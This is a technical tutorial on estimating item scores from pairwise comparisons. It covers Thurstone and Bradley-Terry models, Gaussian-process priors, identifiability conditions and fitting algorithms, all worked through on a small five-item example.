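# Inferring scores for items from pairwise comparisons: Bradley-Terry, kernel and Gaussian-process methods

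## Comparisons, hidden scores and the three families of models

In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two things at a time and picks one, such as the better essay, the sweeter drink or the more helpful answer, without giving either a mark. The things compared are called *items*, whether they are chess players, images or responses from a language model. The statistical task is to infer a number for each item, called its *score*, from many such choices. These scores make it possible to rank all the items and predict the result for a pair that nobody has judged. Nobody observes the scores directly, but the model assumes that each item has one and that items with higher scores win more often.

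People often find it easier to choose between two items than to score each one. Bradley came to the subject through taste testing, where tasters tire and judge more easily with few samples in front of them. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), he works through a test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons, including 140 between the first and second variants but none between the third and fourth. Both the third and fourth were compared with the first two, so the values he fits can still be used to estimate that a taster would choose the third over the fourth about 62% of the time.

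That prediction makes the strong assumption that one number per item sums up everything that matters in any comparison. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and each pair could have its own winning probability. Scores replace those 4,950 unknowns with 99, the differences in score between a reference item and each of the others. Scores cannot represent items that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A later section covers how to test for such circles.

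In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone described each judgment as a contest between two fluctuating impressions, using examples such as handwriting specimens and lifted weights. Around the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted a fair way to rank chess players who had not all met equally often. His paper, dated 1928 or 1929 in bibliographies and published in English in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, gave each player a positive playing strength. The field then saw little work for about 25 years, according to the statistician Glickman in *Introductory note to 1928*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's model again in 1952, perhaps without knowing of him, and it now carries their names. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) kept Thurstone's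 noise but made the score a function of an item's features, so a model could score items no judge had seen.

### The running example

The example from here on has five items, A to E. Judges compared each pair among A, B and C ten times. A beat B 7 to 3, B beat C 6 to 4, and A beat C 8 to 2. D has only one comparison, a win over C, and E has none. Every item except D also has a measured value for a single feature, which is 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 1.5 for E.

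### From noisy scores to choice probabilities

A beat B seven times out of ten, and a model has to leave room for the other three. Thurstone supposed that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next. In modern notation, the judge perceives item i at the value

b_i = u_i + e_i

where u_i is the fixed score and e_i is random noise, drawn afresh each time. The judge picks i over j when b_i is larger than b_j, which happens when e_j − e_i is smaller than u_i − u_j. The winning probability therefore depends on the scores only through their difference, and the function that turns this difference into a probability is the *link function*. Its shape follows from the distribution of the noise.

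Suppose first that the noise on each item is Gaussian, independent, and has standard deviation σ. The difference of two such noises is again Gaussian, with variance 2σ², so

P(i beats j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the Thurstone model, with its normal or *probit* link. It is the simplest of five cases in Thurstone's paper. His general law lets each item have its own amount of noise and lets the two noises correlate, since a judge in a generous mood may rate both handwriting specimens a little high. But a separate correlation for every pair adds an unknown for every observed proportion, and the equations then have no unique solution. Thurstone himself recommended the equal-noise case only "for rather coarse scaling". It is the one most people now mean by his name.

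Gumbel noise leads to the other standard link. A Gumbel variable has a distribution with a long right tail, and it falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The derivation takes four steps, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives them in a slightly more general form.

1. Write γ_i = exp(u_i) for the *strength* of item i. Adding the score to the noise shifts the distribution, so the perceived value b_i falls below x with probability exp(−γ_i exp(−x)).
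2. Item i wins with a perceived value of x if b_j falls below x. The density of this event is the density of b_i at x, which is γ_i exp(−x) exp(−γ_i exp(−x)), times exp(−γ_j exp(−x)).
3. The product is γ_i exp(−x) exp(−(γ_i + γ_j) exp(−x)). That is the fraction γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j) times the density of a Gumbel variable whose strength is γ_i + γ_j.
4. A density integrates to one over all x, so only the fraction remains.

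Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by γ_i gives the Bradley-Terry model in terms of scores:

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

Under this *logistic* link, a score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. A's record of 7 to 3 against B suggests a difference of log(7/3), or 0.85, and B's record of 6 to 4 against C suggests 0.41. Score differences add, so A should lead C by about 1.25, which corresponds to a 78% chance of winning. The judges chose A in 80% of the comparisons between A and C.

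Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why the noise might be Gumbel, in which a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the judge responds to the average of the stimuli, the sensation is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If the judge responds to the largest of them, the sensation follows an extreme-value distribution, of which the Gumbel is the most notable, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. A good fit does not confirm this explanation, because other assumptions lead to the same formula. Gumbel noise reflected left to right, with the long tail on the low side, produces exactly the same logistic link, and Hamilton and colleagues collect some two dozen other derivations, one of which starts from the game of conkers. Glickman points out that Zermelo asserted the model without deriving it.

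The choice between the two links seldom matters much. The normal curve Φ(z) and the rescaled logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−1.702z)) never differ by more than one percentage point. The factor 1.702 is chosen to keep the largest gap small. Matching the spread of the two noise differences would suggest 1.81 instead, based on the variance of π²/6 that lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, give for standard Gumbel noise. In the running example, chaining A over B and B over C predicts that A beats C 78.2% of the time with the normal link and 77.8% with the logistic link, a difference that ten comparisons could not detect. In relative terms, the curves differ much only in the tails. Where the normal link gives an upset a probability of 1 in 740, the rescaled logistic link gives it about 1 in 166, so the choice deserves more thought when the data contain very lopsided pairs.

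Bradley compares this choice to the one between logits and probits in biological assay, and cites a comparison in which the two models gave very similar results on tests of typewriter carbon paper. He prefers the logistic version largely because it has more extensions. There is also a mathematical reason to prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, given how often each pair of items was compared, the items' total wins contain all the data's information about their scores. Among models in which each result depends only on the two items' strengths, only the logistic link has this property.

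### The likelihood of a set of comparisons

The *likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the observed choices, treated as a function of the scores. If the judgments are independent once the scores are fixed, their probabilities multiply. Let c_ij be the number of times that i beat j. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L(u) = sum over all i and j of c_ij × log P(i beats j)

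With the logistic link, each win of i over j contributes −log(1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j))) to the log-likelihood. The full log-likelihood also includes a constant for the number of orders in which the results could have occurred, but it doesn't depend on the scores, so it cancels when comparing different sets of scores.

Strengths of 7 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C give A a 70% chance against B, B a 60% chance against C, and A a 7-in-9 chance against C. With these strengths, the thirty comparisons among the items are about 19 times as probable as they would be if all three had equal scores, making every choice a coin toss. Slightly different strengths make the comparisons even more probable. The scores that maximize the likelihood are the *maximum likelihood estimate*, and the section on fitting one score per item gives the algorithms for finding it.

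The usual likelihood assumes that comparisons are independent, which is often untrue. Ten verdicts from one judge who remembers the first are not ten separate pieces of evidence. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the likelihood also treats the schedule of comparisons as unrelated to the scores, whereas in real networks of comparisons the schedule and the results may depend on each other.

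The formula also shows why the comparisons don't determine scores for D and E. D contributes one factor, its chance of beating C, which keeps growing towards one as D's score rises. D has no losses to offset this, so no finite score is best. E appears in no factor, so any score for E fits equally well.

### Priors, kernels and Gaussian processes

A *prior* is a probability distribution that the analyst chooses for the scores before looking at the comparisons. The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use a simple prior for the Bradley-Terry model, in which each score independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This prior makes very large scores improbable, which keeps D's score finite. It helps much less with E, whose distribution remains the one the analyst chose.

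A prior can also tie scores together. A *covariance kernel* is a function that takes the features of two items and returns the covariance of their scores, which measures how strongly a high score for one goes with a high score for the other. (It must be built so that no combination of scores ever has a negative variance.) Chu and Ghahramani's example is the Gaussian kernel, which for a single feature x is

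k(x, x′) = exp(−κ(x − x′)² / 2)

The number κ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. With κ = 1, E has a covariance of 0.88 with both A and B, its neighbours on either side, and 0.32 with C. The covariance between A and C, at opposite ends, is 0.14. Every score has variance 1, so these covariances are also correlations. Before any comparisons, the difference between the scores of A and E therefore has a standard deviation of 0.48, while the difference between A and C has a standard deviation of 1.32. Under the independent prior, the standard deviation is 1.41 for every pair, however similar the items are.

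A *Gaussian process* extends this idea from a list of items to every possible value of the features. It is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of feature values, the function's values are jointly Gaussian, with a mean that analysts usually set to zero and covariances that come from the kernel. An item's score is the function's value at that item's features, u_i = f(x_i). The analyst does not have to choose a fixed formula for f, such as a straight line. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary Alice, who prefers different indoor temperatures for exercising, working and relaxing. She judges 19 of the 120 possible pairs of sixteen temperatures. A Gaussian process can represent her three peaks, which a straight line cannot, and it uses her answers about 19 degrees to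 help estimate the score of 20 degrees.

The prior and the link can be chosen separately. Chu and Ghahramani combine a Gaussian-process prior with Thurstone's normal link, and the Stanford slides combine one with Bradley and Terry's logistic link. A later section drops the assumption that the link is known.

### What the items share

The three families of models differ in how evidence about one item reaches another.

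With *free scores*, as in the basic Bradley-Terry model, each item has its own score, and items affect each other's scores only through comparisons. For example, a win over B raises an item's score more if B has beaten C. The model can represent any ordering of the items, whatever their features, but it can't estimate a new item's score until that item has been compared.

In *kernel and Gaussian-process models*, a single function maps each item's features to its score. A comparison between A and B therefore also shifts the scores of items similar to either one, including items outside the data. These models can't account for differences that the features leave out, so two items with identical features must receive identical scores, even if one has beaten the other a hundred times in a row.

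The third family adds the two parts together:

u_i = f(x_i) + a_i

Here a_i is the *item effect*, the part of the score that belongs to item i alone. Fang and colleagues describe versions in which f is a linear function of the features and others in which it is a neural network. With all the item effects set to zero, the neural-network version has the same form as the reward models that developers train on human preferences between language-model responses. When a model includes both f and the item effects, the data may not be enough to determine how much of A's success to credit to its feature and how much to its item effect, a problem that doesn't arise with either part alone.

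For the five items of the example, the families compare as follows.

| Item | Evidence | Free scores | Kernel or Gaussian process | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 comparisons per pair; features 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | One win over C; no feature | Only with a prior | No | Yes, from its item effect and a prior |
| E | No comparisons; feature 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes, from its feature |

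A "yes" in the table means that the model gives a usable score, though it may be inaccurate. D's score in the combined model depends on a single win and the width of the prior. The analyst must also decide how to treat D's missing feature, for instance by leaving f out of D's score. E's score is a guess from its neighbours, which will be good if the feature strongly influences the judges' choices. Only comparisons involving E can show whether it has merits or faults that the feature doesn't capture.

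## Check what the comparisons can determine

Fitting software often prints a score for every item, even when the comparisons don't determine one. In the running example this affects D and E, for different reasons. A few checks on the win counts before fitting will show which items are affected and what would fix the problem.

### The choice of zero

Winning probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Similarly, multiplying all the strengths by the same number doesn't change the probabilities. The analyst has to fix the zero point with a constraint, usually that the scores sum to zero or that a chosen reference item has a score of zero. The maximum likelihood estimates for A, B and C are as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

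| Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is the reference item | 1.33 (0.60) | 0.44 (0.55) | 0 |
| Scores sum to zero | 0.74 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.32) | −0.59 (0.33) |

A leads C by 1.33 in both rows, and the standard error of that lead is 0.60 in both. Other constraints also work, as long as adding a constant to every score breaks them. For example, some software makes the strengths sum to one, which puts the zero in yet another place. Requiring A and B to have equal scores doesn't work, because adding a constant keeps them equal and so the zero is still undetermined. The data also contradict that equality.

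Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend the sum-to-zero constraint because it gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. Using a reference item instead means subtracting its estimated score from all the others, which adds the error in that estimate to every other score. With n items, the total variance rises by n times the variance of the reference item's score under the sum-to-zero constraint. In the table, making C the reference doubles the total from 0.33 to 0.67.

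The effect can be much larger when the reference item has few comparisons. In a survey used by Wu and colleagues, 52 members of a university department made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The R package BradleyTerry2 uses the first item in the data as the reference by default. In this survey that was "Virtual Meeting", which appeared in only 8 comparisons, and every other activity had a very wide confidence interval. Under the sum-to-zero constraint, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others had fairly narrow ones.

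The recommendation is about how to present scores, since neither constraint adds information. Wu and colleagues observe that the wide intervals make it hard to tell which activities people prefer. An analyst can avoid this problem by computing the standard error of the difference between two activities' scores, which is the same under both constraints. A reference item still makes sense when one item is a natural choice and has many comparisons, such as the product now on sale.

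### Items with no path between them

One constraint is enough only if the comparisons link all the items. The *comparison graph* has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that judges have compared. The graph is connected if a path of edges joins every pair of items.

Suppose that P beat Q 7 to 3 and R beat S 6 to 4, with no other comparisons. The likelihood depends on two differences, u_P − u_Q and u_R − u_S, whose best values are 0.85 and 0.41. Nothing ties one pair to the other. Both of these sets of scores sum to zero and fit the results equally well:

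| | P | Q | R | S | Chance that P beats R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 56% |
| Second set | −0.58 | −1.42 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 14% |

No number of further comparisons within each pair would help to choose between these sets of scores. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that, however many groups there are, no amount of data can rank items from different groups if the design never compares across them. Software may hide this problem. Gradient ascent on the likelihood, starting with all scores at zero, will return the first set because the gradient never changes the average score of either pair, so the ranking of P above R comes from the starting point.

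In the running example, A, B, C and D form one group and E stands alone. (Reward models face a version of this problem, with a free constant for each prompt, when judges only compare responses to the same prompt.)

Over time, a real comparison schedule can split items into groups with no comparisons between them. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models from users' votes on pairs of answers, regularly retires models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated the possible consequences with seven models of known skill and 2,000 votes under each of two schedules. When every model could be compared with every other, the Bradley-Terry ranking matched the true one. When each model could be compared with only some of the others, four of the seven were ranked in the wrong place. The paper discusses sparse and disconnected graphs together, but more votes on the same pairs will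 eventually correct the ranking only if the graph is connected. If it is disconnected, only votes between the groups can help.

### A score can be identifiable and still have no finite estimate

Fang and colleagues define identifiability relative to the comparison graph. Scores are identifiable if no other scores satisfying the constraint would give the same probabilities for the pairs in the graph. A connected graph is sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model, but mixtures of several populations of judges need more than a connected graph. The definition does not depend on the results of the comparisons, because it concerns what an analyst could learn by repeating the same comparisons forever.

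D passes this test because it has been compared with C. If judges repeated that comparison ten thousand times, D's share of the wins would determine how far apart the two scores are. But they made it only once, and D won, so the fit keeps improving as D's score rises, even though D's true score may be ordinary. A lead of 3 over C gives the win a probability of 95%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%.

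The maximum likelihood estimate is finite, and unique once the zero is fixed, exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. This general condition is usually credited to L. R. Ford, who published it in 1957, though Bong and Rinaldo credit Zermelo with a proof as well.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the condition is necessary. Suppose one group has won every comparison with the other. Doubling the strengths of all its members leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more probable, and the same is true of every further doubling.

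The condition is also sufficient. If the scores are spread over a very wide range, there must be a large gap between some two neighbours in the ordering, and Ford's condition guarantees that an item below the gap has beaten an item above it. If the gap is g, that upset contributes less than −g to the log-likelihood, and the other results cannot offset it because no contribution is positive. The log-likelihood therefore falls without limit as the scores spread out, so its maximum lies at finite values. The maximum is unique up to a common shift because the log-likelihood curves downwards in every other direction.

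For D, the failing split puts D on one side and A, B and C on the other. D has beaten C, but none of the others has beaten D. A program will keep raising D's score until the improvement per step falls below its tolerance, and then print whatever number it has reached. The problem shows up in the standard error, which is about 148 if the program stops when D leads C by 10, and about 22,000 if it stops at a lead of 20. The scores of A, B and C are still sound, because D's win over C influences them less and less as D's score grows.

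If C won a rematch against D, the estimate for D would become finite and equal to C's, so one more comparison would move D from above everyone to joint last. The estimate would still be very imprecise, because the difference between D and C would have a standard error of 1.41.

### Testing Ford's condition

Twenty items can be split into two groups in more than half a million ways, so in practice one checks Ford's condition with a *directed win graph*, which has an arrow from i to j if i has beaten j at least once. The condition holds exactly when this graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that you can get from any item to any other by following arrows. If you could not get from i to j, then i and the items reachable from it would form a group in which no item had beaten any item outside the group, and splitting the items into that group and the rest would violate the condition.

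1. Choose any item and follow the arrows forwards, listing every item they reach.
2. Return to the same item and follow the arrows backwards, listing every item from which they come.
3. If both lists contain all the items, the graph is strongly connected, because any item can reach any other through the starting one.

The forward list from C contains A and B, which have both lost to C, but not D. The backward list contains A, B and D. D is not on the forward list, so it has no losses.

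Comparisons can fail to determine the scores even when every item has both won and lost. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an example with four teams. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, c and d do the same, and a beats c in the only other game. Every team has a win and a loss, but no chain of wins leads from c or d back to a or b. The fitted probability that b beats d is therefore 1, although they have never met. Extra parameters, such as a home advantage, can make the problem worse. If the home team won all four games between a and b and between c and d, and a beat c away, a model with a home advantage can fit all five results with probability 1.

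When the test fails, Butler and Whelan use the paths between each pair of items to sort out what the data still determine:

| Paths in the win graph | Fitted probability that i beats j | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| From i to j and from j to i | Between 0 and 1 | Any pair among A, B and C |
| From i to j only | 1 | D against A, B or C |
| Neither | Any value fits equally well | E against anyone |

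They then set aside the games with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 and fit the rest, which always gives finite estimates. This procedure describes the maximum of the likelihood correctly, but few analysts would want to predict with it. Because D beat the weakest of the other items once, D is predicted to be certain to beat A, the strongest of them. A prior would avoid this certainty.

A simpler check is often enough. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) points out that the win graph is strongly connected if the comparison graph is connected and each item in every compared pair has beaten the other at least once. A, B and C pass this check. Data can fail it and still satisfy Ford's condition. For example, if the only results were that X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, no pair would have wins both ways, but the arrows would still lead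 from every item to every other.

The same paper's argument also gives a rough guide to how many comparisons to plan. With five items, none of which has more than an 80% chance of beating any other, 27 comparisons per pair keep the probability of failure below 5%. This figure is cautious because it requires an upset in every pair. For large collections, Bong and Rinaldo prove a bound that depends on the shape of the comparison graph and the gaps between scores. For 100 items with one comparison per pair, it guarantees a failure probability of at most 20%, provided the best item has at most about a 90% chance of beating the worst. The real risk is much smaller, since an item with a 90% chance in every comparison would win all 99 less than once in 30,000 attempts.

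### What the numbers mean

Score differences are log-odds under the logistic link, so A's lead of 1.33 over C corresponds to odds of 3.8 to 1, or a 79% chance of winning. A given difference means the same odds anywhere on the scale, and because differences add, odds multiply. The fitted odds are 2.43 for A over B and 1.56 for B over C, which multiply to give 3.8 for A over C. This multiplication rule is an assumption of the model, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) argues that it fails in Chatbot Arena when the language models compared are close relatives, such as successive versions from one developer.

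Ratios of scores aren't meaningful because they depend on the constraint. A's score is three times B's when C is the reference, but minus five times B's when the scores sum to zero. For the same reason, a negative score doesn't mean an item is bad, and a score of zero doesn't mean it lacks quality. Ratios of strengths, however, are odds and don't depend on the constraint.

An item's score, and even its sign, can depend on which other items are in the data. If a rematch had left D with the same score as C, including D in the sum-to-zero constraint would raise A's score from 0.74 to 0.89, although nobody had made a new judgment about A. A's lead over C would stay at 1.33.

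The link function sets the unit of the scores. With the logistic link, each unit of lead multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72, so an item that leads by one unit wins 73% of the time. The Elo scale used in chess rescales these scores so that 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, which makes A's lead over C 231 points. The normal link measures differences relative to the spread of the noise. With this link, a 79% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.81. If the link is unknown, the model needs a further constraint to set the unit.

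Two separate fits with the same fixed link nominally share a unit, but the size of their score differences also depends on how consistently the judges choose. Suppose one panel prefers an item to its rival 80% of the time. A second panel has the same taste but picks at random in half of its comparisons, so it prefers the item only 65% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between the same two items is 1.39 for the first panel and 0.62 for the second.

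Separate fits also have separate zeros, so their scores can't be compared unless the fits share some items. With one common item, the analyst can add a constant to all the scores in one fit so that the common item has the same score in both. With two or more, the analyst can also check whether the fits use the same unit. If A leads C by 1.33 in one fit and by half as much in the other, and the difference between those leads is too large to be chance, the two panels of judges probably differ in consistency or in taste. When the judges are similar enough, it is simpler to pool all the comparisons and fit once. In either case the common items need plenty of comparisons, because errors in their scores affect every comparison between the two sets, much as the error in "Virtual Meeting" affected every other activity.

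### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A score keeps growing with more iterations, or the program reaches its iteration limit | An item or group has only wins, or only losses, against the rest | Find the group with the win-graph test. Compare an unbeaten item with strong opponents and a winless one with weak opponents. Otherwise fit each strongly connected group separately, or use a prior |
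| A few items have huge standard errors | Their estimates are infinite, or they have very few comparisons | Run the same test, then collect more comparisons for those items |
| Every item except the reference has a large standard error | The reference item has few comparisons, or its own estimate is infinite | If its estimate is finite, use the sum-to-zero constraint or a well-compared reference; if not, treat it as in the first row |
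| Scores change with the reference item, but differences don't | The zero is arbitrary | None needed; report differences |
| Differences between some items change with the reference item or the starting values | The comparison graph is disconnected, or the model includes features that duplicate the item scores | Compare items across the groups, or report each group separately; remove duplicated features or constrain their effects |
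| Two fits give the same pair of items different gaps | Sampling error, or judges who differ in consistency or taste | Compare the gaps with their standard errors before combining the fits |

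## Fit one score per item with Bradley-Terry

A, B and C satisfy Ford's condition, so exactly one set of centred scores makes their thirty comparisons most probable. No closed formula gives those scores, but several short procedures find them. They all start from the same equation and differ mainly in how they rearrange it.

### Observed wins equal expected wins

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each score is zero at the maximum. As before, c_ij is the number of times i beat j. Let n_ij = c_ij + c_ji be the number of times i and j were compared, and let P_ij be the model's probability that i beats j.

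1. Each win of i over j adds log P_ij to the log-likelihood. With the logistic link, the derivative of this term with respect to u_i is 1 − P_ij.
2. Each loss adds log(1 − P_ij), whose derivative is −P_ij.
3. Together, the meetings of i and j contribute c_ij(1 − P_ij) − c_ji P_ij, which simplifies to c_ij − n_ij P_ij.
4. Adding over all of i's opponents and setting the total to zero gives

sum over j of c_ij = sum over j of n_ij P_ij

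The left side is the number of comparisons i won, which we call w_i. The right side is i's expected number of wins against the same opponents under the model. A won 15 comparisons, B won 9 and C won 6. At the maximum likelihood scores of 0.74, −0.15 and −0.59, A has a 70.9% chance against B and a 79.1% chance against C, so its expected wins are 7.09 + 7.91 = 15. The fit matches A's total but not its separate records of 7 and 8.

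### Zermelo's iteration

In terms of strengths, P_ij is γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j), and the equation can be solved for the γ_i in the numerator:

γ_i = w_i / (sum over j of n_ij / (γ_i + γ_j))

The unknown strengths still appear on the right, so Zermelo's method is to guess them, compute the right side, and use the results as the next guess.

1. Set every strength to 1.
2. For each item, divide its wins by the sum of n_ij / (γ_i + γ_j) over its opponents.
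3. Divide all the strengths by their geometric mean, which makes the scores sum to zero.
4. Repeat until the strengths stop changing.

With equal strengths, the sum in step 2 is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10 for each of A, B and C, so the first update gives 15/10 = 1.5, 9/10 = 0.9 and 6/10 = 0.6. After centring, the scores are 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44, which are in the right order but too close together. Later passes spread them out, and after the sixth every score is within 0.01 of its final value.

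Hunter showed in 2004 that this iteration is a case of *minorization-maximization*, which replaces a difficult function with an easier one that lies below it. The log-likelihood is difficult to maximize because the term −log(γ_i + γ_j) depends on two strengths at once. The tangent line to this term at the current strengths lies below it everywhere else. Replacing the term with its tangent line leaves a separate problem for each item, and the solution is Zermelo's update. Because the easier function equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and never exceeds it, any step that raises the easier function also raises the log-likelihood.

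### Newman's rearrangement

Zermelo's iteration can be very slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, starts from the same equation but keeps wins and losses apart:

sum over j of c_ij γ_j / (γ_i + γ_j) = γ_i × (sum over j of c_ji / (γ_i + γ_j))

Dividing by the sum on the right gives a new update:

γ_i = (sum over j of c_ij γ_j / (γ_i + γ_j)) / (sum over j of c_ji / (γ_i + γ_j))

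Each new strength goes into the calculation for the next item straight away. From equal strengths, the first pass is:

1. For A, the top is 7 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/2 = 7.5 and the bottom is 3/2 + 2/2 = 2.5, so A becomes 3.0.
2. For B, with A now at 3, the top is 3 × 3/4 + 6 × 1/2 = 5.25 and the bottom is 7/4 + 4/2 = 3.75, so B becomes 1.4.
3. For C, the top is 2 × 3/4 + 4 × 1.4/2.4 = 3.83 and the bottom is 8/4 + 6/2.4 = 4.5, so C becomes 0.85.

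The centred scores are 0.67, −0.09 and −0.59. A second pass brings all three within 0.01 of their maximum-likelihood values. Newman proves that each update raises the log-likelihood unless the strength is already at its best value given the others, so the procedure always reaches the maximum when one exists.

The denominator contains only losses. D has none, so its first update divides by zero and the program fails immediately instead of printing a large number that looks like an estimate.

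Newman's formula may never converge if a program updates all the strengths simultaneously. Suppose P has beaten Q 7 to 3 and there are no other items. The formula then reduces to γ_P = (7/3)γ_Q and γ_Q = (3/7)γ_P. If both strengths start at 1 and the program updates them simultaneously, they become 7/3 and 3/7, then return to 1, and keep alternating forever. If it updates P first and uses the new value to update Q, the strengths become 7/3 and 1, which is the exact answer, after one pass.

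The same trouble affects any *bipartite* comparison graph, where the items form two groups and are compared only across groups, such as students and the test problems they attempt. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* measures how fast the iterations converge near the solution by a convergence factor, the fraction of the error that remains after one more pass. The factors below are for 500 simulated items with similar strengths.

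| Comparison graph | Zermelo, simultaneous | Zermelo, in turn | Newman, simultaneous | Newman, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen evenly | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.375 | 0.149 |
| Two clusters with few links between them | 0.919 | 0.897 | 0.837 | 0.706 |
| Nearly bipartite | 0.683 | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

On the nearly bipartite graph, Newman's method gains a decimal digit of accuracy about every pass when it updates items in turn, but only about every twelve passes when it updates them simultaneously, which is slower than Zermelo's method. Fang and colleagues warn that the simultaneous version may diverge on such graphs. It still converged in these tests, but it failed to converge on an exactly bipartite graph, where the factor was 1 and errors did not shrink. When twenty items were arranged in a circle and each had beaten only the next, the factor exceeded 1, so errors grew. Updating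 in turn converged in every case, so there is little reason to use the simultaneous version.

### Gradient steps, logistic regression and Elo

The derivation of the estimating equation also gives the gradient of the log-likelihood, which for each item is its observed wins minus its expected wins. Gradient ascent adds a multiple of this difference to the score:

u_i ← u_i + η (w_i − expected wins of i)

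The step size is η. When all scores start at 0, the expected number of wins is 10 for each of A, B and C, so the gradients are 5, −1 and −4. A step size of 0.1 moves the scores to 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. Steps that are too large overshoot, and a safe size depends on the comparison graph. Fang and colleagues use 4/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's *Laplacian*. This matrix has each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal, and each other entry is minus the number of comparisons between the two items. For A, B and C, λ is 30, so the step size is 0.133 and the first step moves the scores to 0.67, −0.13 and −0.53.

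Most analysts can leave these steps to standard software, because the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression. Each comparison becomes a row of data with 1 in the column of the first item, −1 in the column of the second and 0 elsewhere, and the outcome records whether the first item won. The regression has no intercept, and dropping one item's column makes that item the reference. This software often uses Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives to take better steps. Newman considers it fastest for small problems, but the time per step grows with the cube of the number of items.

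The Elo system takes a gradient step after each game instead of after a pass through all the data. On the Elo scale, the winner gains K times its predicted probability of losing, and the loser drops by the same number of points. A leads C by 231 points, so with K = 32, A gains 6.7 points if it wins and drops 25.3 if it loses. These gains and losses balance on average at the fitted win rate of 79.1%, as the estimating equation requires.

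Elo's step size does not shrink as games accumulate, so its ratings keep fluctuating around the maximum likelihood scores and depend on the order of the games. Not shrinking the step is useful for rating chess players, whose strength changes, but it only adds noise to the scores of a fixed set of essays or images.

### Rank Centrality

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) instead uses a random walk between items that tends to move towards winners. It estimates each item's strength as the fraction of time the walk spends there in the long run.

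1. For each pair, find the share of comparisons that each item won.
2. From item i, let the walker move to j with probability equal to j's share of the wins over i, divided by a constant d. The constant must be large enough that the probabilities of leaving i never exceed 1 in total.
3. Let the walker stay at i with the remaining probability.
4. Find the *stationary distribution*, the set of long-run fractions that one more move leaves unchanged.
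5. Take logarithms and centre them to get scores.

With d = 2, the walker moves from A to B with probability 0.15 and to C with probability 0.10. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.35 and to C with probability 0.20. From C, it moves to A with probability 0.40 and to B with probability 0.30. In the long run, the walker spends fractions 0.596, 0.248 and 0.156 of its time at A, B and C. As a check, the flow out of A is 0.596 × 0.25 = 0.149, and the flow into A is 0.248 × 0.35 + 0.156 × 0.40, which is also 0.149. The centred scores are 0.74, −0.14 and −0.60, almost the same as the maximum likelihood scores.

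The method works because a walker distributed in proportion to the strengths would move from i to j as often as from j to i if the win shares exactly followed the Bradley-Terry model. Both flows would be proportional to γ_i γ_j / (γ_i + γ_j). Real win shares only approximate the model's probabilities, so the two sets of scores differ a little.

Newman's version of the estimating equation also describes a balance of flows, with movement from i to j at the rate c_ji / (γ_i + γ_j). Fang and colleagues describe iterative Luce spectral ranking, which computes these rates from the current strengths, takes the stationary distribution as the new strengths, and repeats. When every pair has been compared equally often, the first round from equal strengths is the same as Rank Centrality. The rounds converge to the maximum likelihood estimate, and for A, B and C the second round is within 0.001 of it.

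| Method | First round: A, B, C | Second round: A, B, C | Rounds until all scores are within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zermelo, simultaneous | 0.48, −0.04, −0.44 | 0.62, −0.08, −0.54 | 6 |
| Newman, in turn | 0.67, −0.09, −0.59 | 0.75, −0.16, −0.59 | 2 |
| Gradient, step 0.133 | 0.67, −0.13, −0.53 | 0.72, −0.14, −0.58 | 3 |
| Rank Centrality, then repeated | 0.74, −0.14, −0.60 | 0.74, −0.15, −0.59 | 2 |

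A round of the last method costs more than a round of the others, because it includes finding a stationary distribution.

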